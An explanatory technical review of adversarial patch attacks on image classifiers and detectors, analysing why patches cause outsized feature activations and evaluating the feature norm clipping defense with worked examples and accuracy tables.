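# Suppressing the activations that adversarial patches cause inside vision networks

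## Patch attacks and how a vision network turns features into a decision

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker sets freely so that a vision network gives a wrong answer. Most earlier work on adversarial examples (inputs built to make a network err) let the attacker change every pixel, but only by an amount too slight for a person to notice. A patch can be conspicuous but is confined to one region, so a person can print it and stick it on a wall. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) put a printed sticker on a table beside a banana. The classifier VGG16 classified the scene as "banana" with 97% confidence before they added the sticker, and as "toaster" with 99% confidence afterward.

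### The attack as an optimization problem

Write the clean image as x and the patch as p. A mask M, the same size as the image, holds ones where the patch goes and zeros elsewhere. An operation A(p, t) rotates, scales and shifts the patch by a transformation t, so that it lands where the mask has its ones. In the notation of Yu, Chen and colleagues, in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, the patched image x′ is then

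x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ A(p, t)

where ⊙ multiplies matching pixels. The first term cuts the region out of the photograph and the second fills the hole. The formula puts no limit on how far the new pixels may differ from the old ones.

Brown and colleagues wanted a universal patch, one that works on many images and at many positions. They therefore chose p to maximize an average:

average over images x and transformations t of log Pr(target class | x′)

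At each step the optimizer pastes the current patch onto training images at random positions, angles and scales, computes how the objective would change with each pixel of the patch, and adjusts those pixels. The network's weights stay fixed. Averaging over images pushes the patch to work on any background, and averaging over transformations helps it keep working when photographed. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) identifies two stages that degrade a printed patch, manufacture (printer resolution, paper) and re-photographing (lighting, blur, distance, angle).

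Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, kept the masking and changed the objective. Their attack works on logits, the raw class scores that a network computes before it converts them to probabilities, and maximizes

logit(target class) − logit(class the network currently predicts)

so that each step both raises the target and lowers its strongest rival. Their patch measured 42 by 42 pixels on a 299 by 299 image, about 2% of the area. When they optimized it for a single image and position it was brittle: a shift of one pixel brought the original answer back. Drawing a random image and a random position at each step removed most of that brittleness. They then placed these universal patches, with pixel values in the ordinary range, in the corner of 100 unseen images. The target became the top class in 74.1% of attempts, though with at least 90% confidence in only 28.3%.

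Researchers commonly test defenses against both attacks, usually in the white-box setting, where the attacker knows the model. Yu and colleagues report that, without a defense, either attack reduces the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer classifier, from 76.1% to 0.3% on ImageNet. ImageNet is a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes.

The two original papers give different accounts of why the patch works. Brown and colleagues suspected that it is far more salient to the network than any real object; a picture of an actual toaster, pasted in as a control, was much less effective than the optimized patch. Karmon and colleagues tested this idea by using gradients to find which pixel changes would undo the error. Many of those changes fell outside the patch, and in some images almost none fell inside it. This evidence against salience seems weaker than it first looks, since a gradient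 shows which pixels would most easily change the network's current answer, and these need not be the pixels that produced it. Settling the question requires examining the activations themselves.

### Targeted, untargeted and object-hiding attacks

Both attacks above are targeted, meaning they succeed when the network outputs the class the attacker picked, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) note in *PatchGuard* that untargeted attacks are easier to launch and so harder to defend against. This matters when comparing a defense tested only against "toaster" with one tested against every wrong label.

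Attackers can also try to hide an object from a detector. A detector such as YOLOv2 divides the scene into a grid and proposes several boxes per cell, each with an objectness score (how likely the box is to contain anything) and a score for every class. To hide an object, the attack has to push the object's score below the detection threshold in all of those boxes. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, did this by minimizing the highest "stop sign" probability in any box. Their printed poster hid the sign from YOLOv2 in 72.5% of outdoor video frames.

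People are harder to hide than stop signs because they vary so much in shape and clothing. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) optimized a patch about 40 cm square to minimize the detector's objectness score. The patch cut the share of people detected in a set of pedestrian photographs from 100% to 26.46%. A patch of random noise cut it to 87.14%, and a patch optimized to minimize only the "person" score cut it to 77.58%. Because a hiding patch is designed to remove evidence and a toaster patch to add it, a defense that works against one may not work against the other.

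### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which slides small filters across the previous layer's output. Each layer produces a feature map, a grid with a feature vector at each location. Each number in a feature vector is an activation, and one filter's activations across the whole grid form a channel. The feature norm is the Euclidean length of a feature vector, the square root of the sum of its squared activations.

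The grid gets coarser with depth. In GoogLeNet, a classifier from 2014, the last map has only 7 by 7 locations. Many networks then apply global average pooling, which averages all the feature vectors of the last map into one. A final linear layer has a weight vector w and a constant b for each class, and the logit for that class is the dot product of w with the pooled vector, plus b. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

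Both pooling and the linear layer are linear operations, so their order makes no difference. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used this fact to draw maps of which regions support which class. For N locations with feature vectors f₁ to f_N,

w · (f₁ + … + f_N)/N + b = [(w · f₁ + b) + … + (w · f_N + b)]/N

On the left the network pools and then classifies, while on the right it classifies each location separately and averages the results. Xiang and colleagues call the scores at one location "local logits" and the score for one class at that location "class evidence".

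A map of 2 by 2 locations with two channels is enough to check this by hand. Let the weights be (2, −1) for "dog" and (−1, 2) for "toaster", and let b be zero for both. The last row of the table replaces the bottom-right vector with one that a patch might cause.

| Location | Feature vector | Norm | Dog score | Toaster score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (3, 0) | 3.0 | 6 | −3 |
| Top right | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 3 | 0 |
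| Bottom left | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom right, clean | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 2 | −1 |
| Bottom right, patched | (1, 9) | 9.1 | −7 | 17 |

On the clean image, the pooled vector is (2, 0.25), which gives logits of 3.75 for dog and −1.5 for toaster. Averaging the four local scores gives the same logits, 15/4 and −6/4. With the patch, the pooled vector becomes (2, 2.5) and the logits become 1.5 for dog and 3 for toaster, which again match the local averages, 6/4 and 12/4. The network now classifies the image as a toaster, even though three of the four locations still favour dog.

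The three clean locations give dog a lead of 18 points. A vector (u, v) at the fourth location adds 3(v − u) to the toaster side, so the attacker needs v − u to exceed 6. Most such networks set negative activations to zero, in which case any vector that changes the answer to toaster must be longer than 6, twice the length of the longest clean vector in the map. The attack in this example works only because averaging does not limit how much one location can contribute. Yu and colleagues found that real patches also tend to produce unusually long vectors at their own location.

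### How far one pixel reaches

The example assumes that the patch affects only one location. Whether this holds depends on the receptive field, the set of pixels that can affect a given feature vector. ResNet-50's receptive field is 483 by 483 pixels, according to Xiang and colleagues, which is larger than the 224 by 224 images such a network commonly receives. A small patch therefore lies within the receptive field of most feature vectors in the last map. BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50 with many of its filters shrunk to a single pixel, can have a receptive field as small as 9 by 9 or 17 by 17 pixels, so a small patch can affect only the few locations near it.

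But the pixels in a receptive field do not influence the output equally. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured a pixel's influence by the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel, and explained the differences by counting paths. A central pixel has many more paths through the layers to the output than a pixel at the edge. In one dimension, with ten layers of filters two pixels wide, the middle pixel has 252 paths to the output and each outermost pixel has one. As layers are added, these counts approach a bell curve. The effective receptive field is the central part where the influence is not negligible.

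The two fields grow at different rates. For n layers of k by k filters with uniform weights, moved one pixel at a time, the full receptive field is n(k − 1) + 1 pixels wide, while the standard deviation of the bell curve is √(n(k² − 1)/12). With 20 layers of 3 by 3 filters, the full field is 41 pixels wide, but about 95% of the influence along each axis falls within the middle 15 pixels.

The derivation covers linear networks and needs further independence assumptions for networks that set negative activations to zero. Trained networks still show the same pattern. Luo and colleagues measured a segmentation network whose full field was 505 by 505 pixels. Its effective field had a diameter of about 100 pixels before training and about 150 after. For ResNet-50, Yu and colleagues measured an effective radius of 71 pixels. So a patch can slightly change nearly every feature vector in the last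 map, but it strongly changes only those near it. The single corrupted cell in the table is a simplification, but it is roughly right.

### Where a defense can step in

Defenses inside the network limit, mask or remove activations in the feature maps, or change how the network combines local evidence, without altering the pixels. Other defenses repair the image before the network processes it, or retrain the model on images that contain patches or blocked-out areas. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) repairs the image by damping regions where pixel values change sharply.

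### Three measures of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of test images without a patch that a model classifies correctly. A defense usually lowers it. Adversarial accuracy is the share the model classifies correctly when the images carry an optimized patch. It is measured against a particular attack, with a particular objective, patch size and number of steps. A stronger attack, especially one designed to get past the defense, can lower it.

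Certified accuracy is usually defined, as in *MRCert* (2026), as the fraction of all test images that the defended model both classifies correctly and certifies. Certifying an image means proving that no patch allowed by the threat model (a stated size and shape, any content, usually any position) can change the model's answer. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) does this by covering parts of the image with a set of masks, at least one of which hides the whole patch wherever it is. If the classifier gives the right label under every pair of masks from the set, the voting procedure provably returns that label for every patched version of the image. On ImageNet, *PatchCleanser* reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels.

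The accuracy that a user would like to know is the one under the worst patch the threat model allows. Certified accuracy can only understate it, because a proof may fail on an image that no patch would actually break. Adversarial accuracy can only overstate it, because the attack may have missed a patch that works. For the same model and threat model, then,

certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy

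and the gap can be wide. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, report both figures for a ResNet-50 behind the PatchCleanser procedure. Clean accuracy with the defense was 93.7%, accuracy under attack 85.7% and certified accuracy 60.0%. Their attack optimized each patch against the undefended model at one random position, so 85.7% is probably flattering. Somewhere in the 25.7 points between the two lie images that a better attack would break and images that are safe without a proof, and the figures give no way to separate them. With an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 behind the same defense, the figures were 74.6% and 4.8%.

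A defense with 60% adversarial accuracy has therefore not matched one with 60% certified accuracy, even on the same images and with the same patch size. Papers also label these measures differently. *PatchBlock* (2026) uses "adversarial accuracy" for the attacked model without its defense and "robust accuracy" for the model with it, while other papers use "robust accuracy" for certified accuracy.

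## Why a small patch produces outsized activations

Brown and colleagues attributed a patch's power to its salience to the network, but Karmon and colleagues doubted this after examining gradients. Two later studies examined activations. Xiang and colleagues recorded which class each location in the last feature map favours before and after an attack. Yu and colleagues measured how much a patch changes the feature vectors and estimated how large that change must be for the attack to succeed.

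### What happens at each location

Xiang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of the pixels. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs, plus the validation images of ImageNette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet) and CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes). They made a separate untargeted patch for each image by trying five random positions, running 500 optimization steps at each, and keeping the best result. They then recorded the local prediction at each location, which is the class with the highest local logit there.

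| Dataset | Wrong local predictions, clean | Wrong local predictions, patched | Correct local predictions lost | Wrong final answers, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.9% | 84.4% | 61% | 99.9% |
| ImageNette | 15.3% | 56.4% | 49% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 67.0% | 55% | 95.5% |

On ImageNet, the patch made an additional 24.5% of the local predictions wrong. This net loss equals about three-fifths of the local predictions that were right on the clean images (fourth column). The 24.5% figure looks modest mainly because so many local predictions were already wrong without the patch.

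In the clean column, three in five local predictions are wrong on ordinary ImageNet photographs, yet a ResNet-50 classifies about three quarters of such photographs correctly. This is possible because pooling averages the local scores instead of counting votes, so a few high scores on the object outweigh many background locations that slightly favour another class. By the same reasoning, a patch that flipped many local predictions by small margins would probably do limited damage. Xiang and colleagues therefore also looked at the size of the scores, and among local scores above 20 they found extremely large values for the wrong class.

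This supports the salience account and suggests why the gradients that Karmon and colleagues computed often pointed away from the patch. Pooling weights all locations equally, so removing one point of "toaster" under the patch lowers the overall "toaster" score as much as removing one point on the untouched lawn beside it.

### Four premises

Yu and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the large vectors. It applies to universal patches and to networks that end in global average pooling, and it depends on four premises.

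Pooling averages the N feature vectors of the last map with equal weight, so a patch that changes only a few of them must make those few large enough to outweigh all the rest.

The patch's effect on the feature map is concentrated near the patch. To work out how the change is distributed, Yu and colleagues move in a straight line from the clean image to the patched one. The total change in any activation exactly equals its average gradient along that line, multiplied pixel by pixel with the change in the image and then summed. Only the patch's pixels differ, so only they contribute. Yu and colleagues then approximate the average gradient with the effective receptive field, centred on the activation's location. That field decays like a Gaussian, so the change in the feature vectors should also decay like a Gaussian with distance from the patch. Because a patch has some width, the result is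 a sum of Gaussians with slightly different centres, but the rate of decay stays the same as long as the patch is much smaller than the image. When they measured the change in ResNet-50 at various distances from the patch, it followed a Gaussian-like curve.

The Gaussian is only approximate even in theory, because the convergence Luo and colleagues prove allows single pixels to deviate. They also found that skip connections, the shortcuts around layers that ResNets use, make the field smaller, while subsampling and dilated filters (filters with gaps between their weights) make it larger.

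The effect hardly depends on the image. The argument depends on this because the effective receptive field is an average over many images, whereas each attack happens on one. Yu and colleagues say that experiments can confirm it, and they take the idea from *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020). Zhang and colleagues computed the logits for an image alone, a perturbation alone and the two added together, then correlated the three sets. When the perturbation was moderate random noise, the combined logits still correlated at 0.91 with those of the image. When it was a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion", the correlation with the image fell to nearly zero and the combined logits followed the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues write that the images "behave like noise" to the perturbation. Perturbations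 without a target class also dominated the image, though less. The evidence for small patches is indirect, because these perturbations covered the whole picture, the network was VGG19 and the main experiments used a single photograph.

Class weight vectors are nearly orthogonal, so for two classes chosen at random from a thousand, a feature vector that gives strong evidence for one should give almost none for the other. This near-orthogonality determines how efficiently a single change can both raise the target class's score and lower the true class's score.

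### The lower bound

Write fᵢ for the clean feature vector at location i and dᵢ for the change that the patch causes there. Let g be the lead of the true class over the target class on the clean image, in logits. The answer changes to the target when

(1/N) · [d₁ · (w_target − w_true) + … + d_N · (w_target − w_true)] > g

A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so a successful patch must satisfy

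|d₁| + … + |d_N| > N · g / |w_target − w_true|

This result requires only that the pooling and the final layer be linear. It holds for every patch, universal or not, and it limits the total change but not where the change occurs.

Yu and colleagues use the other premises to turn g into something measurable. Suppose that the clean image gives no evidence for the target, that the constants b are negligible, and that every clean feature vector points along w_true. Then g equals |w_true| times m, the mean length of the clean feature vectors. If the two weight vectors are orthogonal and the target's is no longer than the other, their difference is at most √2 · |w_true| long. The weights cancel, which leaves

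|d₁| + … + |d_N| > N · m / √2

To get from the total to the largest single change, let S be the total divided by the largest, that is, the number of locations over which the change would extend if it had full strength at each. Let R be the ratio of the largest change to the mean clean norm. Then

R > N / (√2 · S)

ResNet-50's last map has 7 by 7 locations for an image of the usual size, so N is 49. If the patch changed only one location, the change there would have to be more than 49/√2, or about 35, times as long as an average clean vector. The change needed at each location falls quickly as the patch affects more of them.

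| Spread S, in locations | Lower bound on R |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34.6 |
| 4 | 8.7 |
| 9 | 3.8 |
| 16 | 2.2 |
| 49 (uniform) | 0.7 |

Yu and colleagues used the 71-pixel radius of ResNet-50's effective receptive field to compute a bound of 2.2, which corresponds to a spread of about 16 locations. They then placed a LaVAN attack patch covering 5% of the image at random positions on ImageNet test images. R exceeded 2.2 on 99.2% of the images.

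The bound is high enough for this test to be informative, at about two thirds of the average R in the same layer (3.39). It is an estimate, though, and it failed on 0.8% of the images. Its weak point is the assumed alignment. Yu and colleagues assume the theoretical maximum for both the alignment of clean vectors with the true class and the alignment of the patch's changes with the direction from true class to target. They concede that real networks reach neither. Imperfect alignment of the patch raises the required R, while imperfect alignment of the clean vectors lowers it. If clean vectors were at 60 degrees to w_true and the patch was perfectly aligned, the bound would halve, to 1.1. Yu and colleagues rely on the two errors roughly cancelling, which they seem to do for ResNet-50 under this attack.

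R also measures the change in a vector rather than its new length. A clean vector of average length that changes by 2.2 times the mean norm could end up anywhere from 1.2 to 3.2 times the mean norm. Yu and colleagues therefore also compared the lengths directly, and the longest vector in the last map was clearly longer on patched images than on clean ones.

### How the change builds up with depth

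The change under the patch is much less striking in earlier layers. Yu and colleagues measured it at the end of each of ResNet-50's four groups of blocks and found that it was, on average, 1.05, 1.80, 2.98 and 3.39 times as long as an ordinary clean vector. The later layers therefore amplify the change relative to clean vectors.

Part of this growth may come from the way they measured it. The shallow maps are fine-grained and rough, so for those maps they used the average change at the centre of the patch instead of the largest change. An average cannot exceed the maximum, so the figures for the shallow maps may be somewhat low.

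Their theory for the earlier layers works backward from a large, localized change in a layer's output to the input that must have produced it. For a single channel in one dimension, they compute the filter that would undo a convolution and show that it decays exponentially away from its centre. With randomly chosen filters, the average decay radius was about the width of the filter. So a localized change in the output usually comes from a localized change in the input. This explains why the effect stays centred on the patch at every depth. The effect's growth has been measured, but the theory does not explain it.

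Because the activations grow from layer to layer, a defense that looks for abnormally large values in the first layers will detect little. Acting at several depths, as the clipping layer of Yu and colleagues does, can interrupt the accumulation before it reaches the last feature map.

### Wide reach and concentrated effect

Xiang and colleagues attribute the success of patches partly to ResNet-50's large receptive field, while Yu and colleagues start from the observation that most feature vectors barely change. These two points are compatible because the effective receptive field, the region that substantially influences a feature, is smaller than the full receptive field. A patch can therefore reach many features but strongly change only some of them.

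If the change at the centre of the patch equals the average ratio of 3.39 and falls off like a Gaussian, it is still 2.1 times as long as a typical clean vector one standard deviation away, 0.46 times as long at two, and 0.04 times as long at three. A change of 0.46 is too small to account for the average, but it can easily flip the local prediction in a background area where "lawn" scores only slightly higher than "fence". The effect therefore appears wider when measured by counting flipped predictions, as Xiang and colleagues did, than when measured by vector length.

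Reach matters for the attacker all the same. In the formula for R, a wider spread means a lower requirement, and a network in which each patch touched only a few locations would force the attacker to make much larger changes there. BagNet, the ResNet variant with small receptive fields, allows a rough calculation. Xiang and colleagues give the number of locations that a patch can touch along one axis as

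(patch width + receptive field − 1) / step between neighbouring fields

rounded up. For a patch 32 pixels wide, a receptive field of 17 and a step of 8, this comes to 6, so the patch touches at most 36 locations in a map of about 26 by 26. Even if it changed all 36 at full strength, R would have to exceed 676/(36√2), or about 13, against 2.2 for ResNet-50. The number inherits all the idealizations above, but the direction agrees with what Xiang and colleagues argue in words, that an attacker who can corrupt only a few features has to make them abnormally large. ResNet-50 lies in between. Its effective field is narrow enough to leave a visible peak at the patch and wide enough to spare the attacker a ratio of 35.

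### Cases that strain the premises

The premise that a patch's effect hardly depends on the image does not hold for a patch made for one image. Zhang and colleagues found that perturbations optimized for a single image correlate only weakly with the combined logits and form recognizable features only together with that image. An attacker who knows the image can also exploit its particular gradients, which may differ greatly from the average field. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions do not cover this case. Their clipping defense still lost only 7.7 points of accuracy against such patches, and they leave the reason as an open question.

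The limit on the total change does not depend on the premise, so a patch made for a single image also needs a large enough total. In Xiang and colleagues' study, each patch was made for a single image and still produced extremely large scores for the wrong class. Large activations are therefore not limited to universal patches, but this explanation is only partial, and nobody has derived a ratio for the single-image case.

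Orthogonal weight vectors are a fair assumption for "beagle" and "toaster" but a poor one for two breeds of hound. When the weight vectors have cosine similarity c, the clean image already gives the target class some evidence, which shrinks the true class's lead. The vectors also lie closer together, so a change of a given size closes less of that lead. With the other idealizations kept, the factor 1/√2 in the bound becomes √((1 − c)/2). The bound on ResNet-50 then drops from 2.2 to about 1.6 for c = 0.5, and to about 1.0 for c = 0.8. An untargeted attack can use whichever class is nearest, so it can often succeed with a smaller change than an attack that must produce "toaster". Yu and colleagues used toaster, black swan, water jug and paper towel as fixed targets, so they did not test this easier attack.

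The Gaussian decay assumes that the patch is small compared with the image in both directions, which a long thin patch may not be. A patch that covers 5% of the image and is four times as wide as it is high extends across 44% of the image's width. Yu and colleagues expect the change to decay more slowly along that axis and the effect to diffuse. In the formula, a spread of 16 locations amounts to about 4 along each axis. A strip across the entire image would raise the horizontal figure to 7 and the total to about 28, and the bound would fall from 2.2 to about 1.2. The attacker would then hardly need unusual vectors. In practice, the 4-to-1 patch reduced the accuracy of the clipping defense by only 2.9 points, though it stretches less than halfway across the image.

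The bound includes the factor N because a patch has to outweigh every other location in the average that global pooling takes. A detector such as YOLOv2 scores each grid cell separately, so it has no such average. To hide a person, a patch only has to affect the boxes that would otherwise report that person.

To hide an object in one cell, the attacker needs a change d with

|d| ≥ (clean objectness score − threshold) / |w_object|

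where w_object is the weight vector for objectness and both scores are values before any squashing function. Setting the constant and the threshold aside, a change about as long as the clean vector itself is always enough, because it can cancel that vector entirely. The result is then a shorter feature vector. So the classifier argument does not carry over, and if large norms appear in detectors, they need another explanation.

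*Improving Adversarial Robustness Against Universal Patch Attacks Through Feature Norm Suppressing* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the clipping work, turns to a channel-aware norm for detectors. An ordinary norm counts all channels alike, but a detector's output depends on some of them far more than on others. Suppose that objectness depends on one channel with weight 0.1 and on another with weight 2. A change of 5 in the first channel moves the score by 0.5, and a change of 1 in the second moves it by 2, yet an ordinary norm treats the first change as larger. Multiplying each channel by the size of its weight before computing the norm would rank the two changes by their effect on the score. A patch's effect could then count as large even where the vector's unweighted norm is typical.

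The paper's code, *FNS* by jschenthu, applies the method to a detector on VOC07, a standard set of photographs with labelled objects, with patches covering 8% of the image. It sets the plain clipping parameter to 1.35, compared with 1.1 for the ImageNet classifiers. The code includes no explanation for the higher value, but a looser cap would make sense if clean detector maps have uneven norms, with long vectors on the objects and short ones elsewhere.

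A vision transformer cuts the image into tiles, represents each tile by a vector called a token, and mixes the tokens in attention layers. The earlier derivation assumed equal, fixed weights, but attention layers compute new weights for every image, and a patch can raise its own weight. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into tiles of 16 by 16, gives 196 tokens. If all of them have the same attention score, each gets 1/196 of the weight. Because a softmax converts the scores into weights, raising one score by about 5.3 gives that token half of the total weight, as much as the other 195 combined.

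The attention score is a dot product between one token's query and another token's key, so it rises when the key gets longer or aligns more closely with the query. Patches seem to exploit both effects. *Defending Against Universal Patch Attacks by Restricting Token Attention in Vision Transformers* (Yu, Chen et al., 2023) reports that patches usually give tokens in the shallow layers a large norm, which draws abnormal attention. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie et al., 2022) shows that moving a single key toward the region where the queries cluster can draw attention from most of them at once. More recently, *STRAP-ViT* (2026) also describes patches as inflating the attention paid to their own token. Because the key's direction matters as well as its length, a patch could gain attention without a large norm.

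### Whether success requires large norms

Nearly all the measurements above come from patches optimized without a penalty on large activations. The objective of Brown and colleagues rewards a higher probability for the target even after the target has won, and LaVAN likewise keeps widening the gap between the two logits. Neither objective limits activations to the minimum needed for success, so we would expect typical patches to exceed it, and they reach a ratio of 3.39 where the estimate requires 2.2. The 99.2% figure also describes only unconstrained patches. An attacker who penalized large activations might find successful patches that behave quite differently.

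The derivation bears more directly on whether large activations are necessary, but it shows only that a patch must cause enough total change to overcome the true class's lead. A large peak follows only when that change is narrowly spread and the lead is comfortable, and the lead varies a lot from image to image. If the lead is a tenth of what the idealized derivation assumes, the required change is also a tenth as large. On ResNet-50, the bound then falls from 2.2 to 0.22, well within the ordinary variation of clean vectors.

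The patch's position also matters, because a patch on the object itself replaces the vectors that supported the true class. Suppose the clean vector there was twice the mean length. A change of 2.2 times the mean length could then leave a new vector only 0.2 times the mean length, pointing toward the wrong class. The average would shift by the full amount of the change, but a search for long vectors would find nothing at that spot. This is an extreme case, because a change can reverse a vector only so far when activations cannot go below zero, but an attacker who is allowed to cover the object can still produce milder versions.

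Yu and colleagues show an example of a patch that succeeded without outsized vectors. The photograph was of chocolate sauce, and the network still gave the wrong answer after their clipping layers had cut the long vectors down. They suspect that the sauce has so little texture that its feature vectors were short. If so, the patch could outweigh them with vectors of ordinary length.

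## Capping the length of feature vectors

A universal patch usually succeeds by making a few feature vectors much longer than the rest, so one defense is to shorten those vectors before they reach the classifier. Yu and colleagues do this with feature norm clipping (FNC), a layer that computes a length limit from each feature map and shortens any vector that exceeds it to that limit. The layer has no weights to train and adds about 5% to the computation in a ResNet-50.

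### The clipping rule

Let fᵢ be the feature vector at location i, |fᵢ| its norm, and m the mean of the norms at all N locations of the map. FNC replaces each vector with

gᵢ = (fᵢ / |fᵢ|) · min(|fᵢ|, α · m)

The first factor is the vector's direction, which stays the same. The second is its new length, which is the smaller of the old length and α times the mean length m. The defender chooses the clipping parameter α, which is between 1.0 and 1.2 in the main classifier experiments. Because m is computed from the image being classified, an image with short feature vectors gets a low limit.

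With the patch, the earlier dog-and-toaster map has a mean norm of 4.1. At α = 1, FNC shortens only the patched vector, from (1, 9) to (0.45, 4.05). The logits become 2.46 for dog and 0.66 for toaster, so the network predicts "dog" again.

Clipping also affects clean images. On the clean version of the same map, the mean norm is 2.1, and FNC shortens the two longest vectors, both of which favour dog. This lowers the dog logit from 3.75 to 3.22. The network still predicts dog, but clipping might change the prediction on an image where the top class has a smaller lead.

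### How a patch raises its own limit

The mean includes the patched vectors, so a patch with very long vectors raises the limit that applies to them. In an invented example with α set to 1, a map has 49 locations, where four patched vectors have norm 100 and the other 45 vectors have norm 1. The mean is (400 + 45)/49, or about 9.1, so one pass of clipping leaves the patched vectors about nine times as long as the clean ones. A second pass uses the new, much lower mean and shortens them to about 1.7.

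| Passes of clipping | Norm of each patched vector | Patched share of total length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90% |
| 1 | 9.1 | 45% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 13% |
| 3 | 1.05 | 9% |

The clean vectors stay at norm 1 throughout, because they are always below the limit.

Suppose also that every clean vector points toward the true class and every patched vector toward the target. Without clipping, the patch succeeds if the total length of its four vectors exceeds that of the 45 clean ones, so each must be longer than 11.25. With one clipping pass, each must start out longer than about 127, and with two passes, longer than about 1,540. Each pass multiplies the required length by about 12, the ratio of all locations to patched ones. A single pass therefore sets no absolute limit on the patch's contribution, though the patch needs much longer vectors to make the same contribution.

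A norm of 100 is far above the usual level in ResNet-50. A map closer to the earlier measurements might have 16 patched vectors of length 3.4, totaling 54.4, and 33 clean ones of length 1, totaling 33. In such a case, small changes in α can decide the outcome. One pass at α = 1 cuts the patched total to 28.5, below the clean total, while one pass at α = 1.2 cuts it only to 34.3, which is still above.

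Clipping at α = 1 can at most reduce the patched vectors to ordinary length. In this second map, the patch would still control 16 of 49 vectors of equal length, all pointing toward the target class. Those 16 would contribute about a third of the average, which is enough for the target to outscore the true class when the true class has only a small lead.

Basing the clipping limit on the median norm instead of the mean would remove most of the patch's influence on that limit. In both invented maps, the median is 1 before any clipping. Yu and colleagues use the mean and rely on repeated clipping.

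The cap also depends on whether the code averages the norms over one map or a whole batch. The published formula averages over one map, but a short implementation in a reader's notes on the paper by Yu and colleagues averages over a whole batch of images. If the first invented map shared a batch with 31 clean maps, the batch mean would be about 1.25, and a single pass would cut the patched vectors to that length instead of 9.1. Testing on such a mixed batch would make the defense look stronger than it is for a single image. The difference largely disappears if every image in the batch carries the same patch.

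### Placing the layers

Convolutions between clipping passes can amplify the patched vectors again. Clipping preserves a vector's direction, so a later filter that responds strongly to that direction can still produce a large output. This is a reason to clip at many depths.

Yu and colleagues put an FNC layer after each of the network's repeated modules. These are the 16 residual blocks (short groups of layers with a shortcut around them) in ResNet-50, the inception modules in Inception-V3, and the inverted residual blocks in MobileNet-V2. They compared the patch's effect at several depths with and without clipping. Clipping reduced the effect at every depth they compared, and the gap between the clipped and unclipped networks widened with depth, so any new amplification between the layers did not cancel the suppression.

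A batch normalization (BatchNorm) layer rescales each channel using a mean and variance recorded during training. Adding clipping layers to a trained network shortens the vectors upstream, so these statistics no longer describe the activations that reach BatchNorm. Yu and colleagues therefore pass training images through the clipped network to record new statistics, without retraining the weights. The code by jschenthu has a separate command for this step on ImageNet for each version of the defense.

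### What the derivative shows

The Jacobian of the clipping layer, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, gives another view of how clipping weakens a patch. For a clipped vector,

∂gᵢ/∂fᵢ = (α · m / |fᵢ|) · (I − Pᵢ) + εᵢ

Here I is the identity matrix, Pᵢ projects onto the direction of fᵢ, and εᵢ is a small correction. The factor (I − Pᵢ) removes the part of a change that only lengthens the vector. The part that turns the vector remains, but it is multiplied by α · m / |fᵢ|, which is less than 1 for any clipped vector. This multiplier is 0.09 in the first pass of the first invented example.

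Pixels under the patch therefore have less influence on the output. Yu and colleagues confirmed this by plotting the effective receptive field of ResNet-50 on patched images. With FNC, the field became visibly darker at the patch than in the benign areas around it.

They treat the correction εᵢ as approximately zero. It arises because a longer fᵢ also raises the mean, and its size is α/N, or about 0.02 in a map of 49 locations. That is negligible for one vector, but an attacker can lengthen all the patched vectors at once, and the corrections then add up to α times the patched share of the map. For four patched locations out of 49, the sum is 0.08, about as large as the main factor of 0.09, so a patch can raise its own limit through the neglected term.

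A derivative also describes only small changes to the current patch. A weaker gradient slows the attacker's search but does not hide its direction. A new patch could still turn the vectors toward the target class while keeping them short.

### Results against white-box attacks

Yu and colleagues optimized their patches against the clipped networks, with gradients passing through the FNC layers. They used the two standard attacks, LaVAN and the one by Brown and colleagues, without adding a penalty on long vectors. The ImageNet patches covered 5% of the image, and their target class was "toaster".

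| Network | Defense | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy, Brown attack | Adversarial accuracy, LaVAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 76.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50 | FNC, α = 1.0 | 72.4% | 58.6% | 58.3% |
| ResNet-50 | FNC, α = 1.1 | 73.3% | 59.6% | 59.5% |
| Inception-V3 | None | 77.9% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Inception-V3 | FNC, α = 1.0 | 71.6% | 58.7% | 58.8% |
| Inception-V3 | FNC, α = 1.1 | 74.3% | 59.6% | 59.0% |
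| MobileNet-V2 | None | 71.6% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| MobileNet-V2 | FNC, α = 1.0 | 64.1% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| MobileNet-V2 | FNC, α = 1.1 | 65.5% | 49.5% | 48.9% |

On ResNet-50, clipping at α = 1.1 lowers clean accuracy by 2.8 points and recovers about 59 of the roughly 76 points lost to the attacks. On MobileNet-V2, the same setting lowers clean accuracy by 6.1 points and recovers less. MobileNet-V2 is also the only one of the three networks with higher adversarial accuracy at α = 1.0 than at 1.1.

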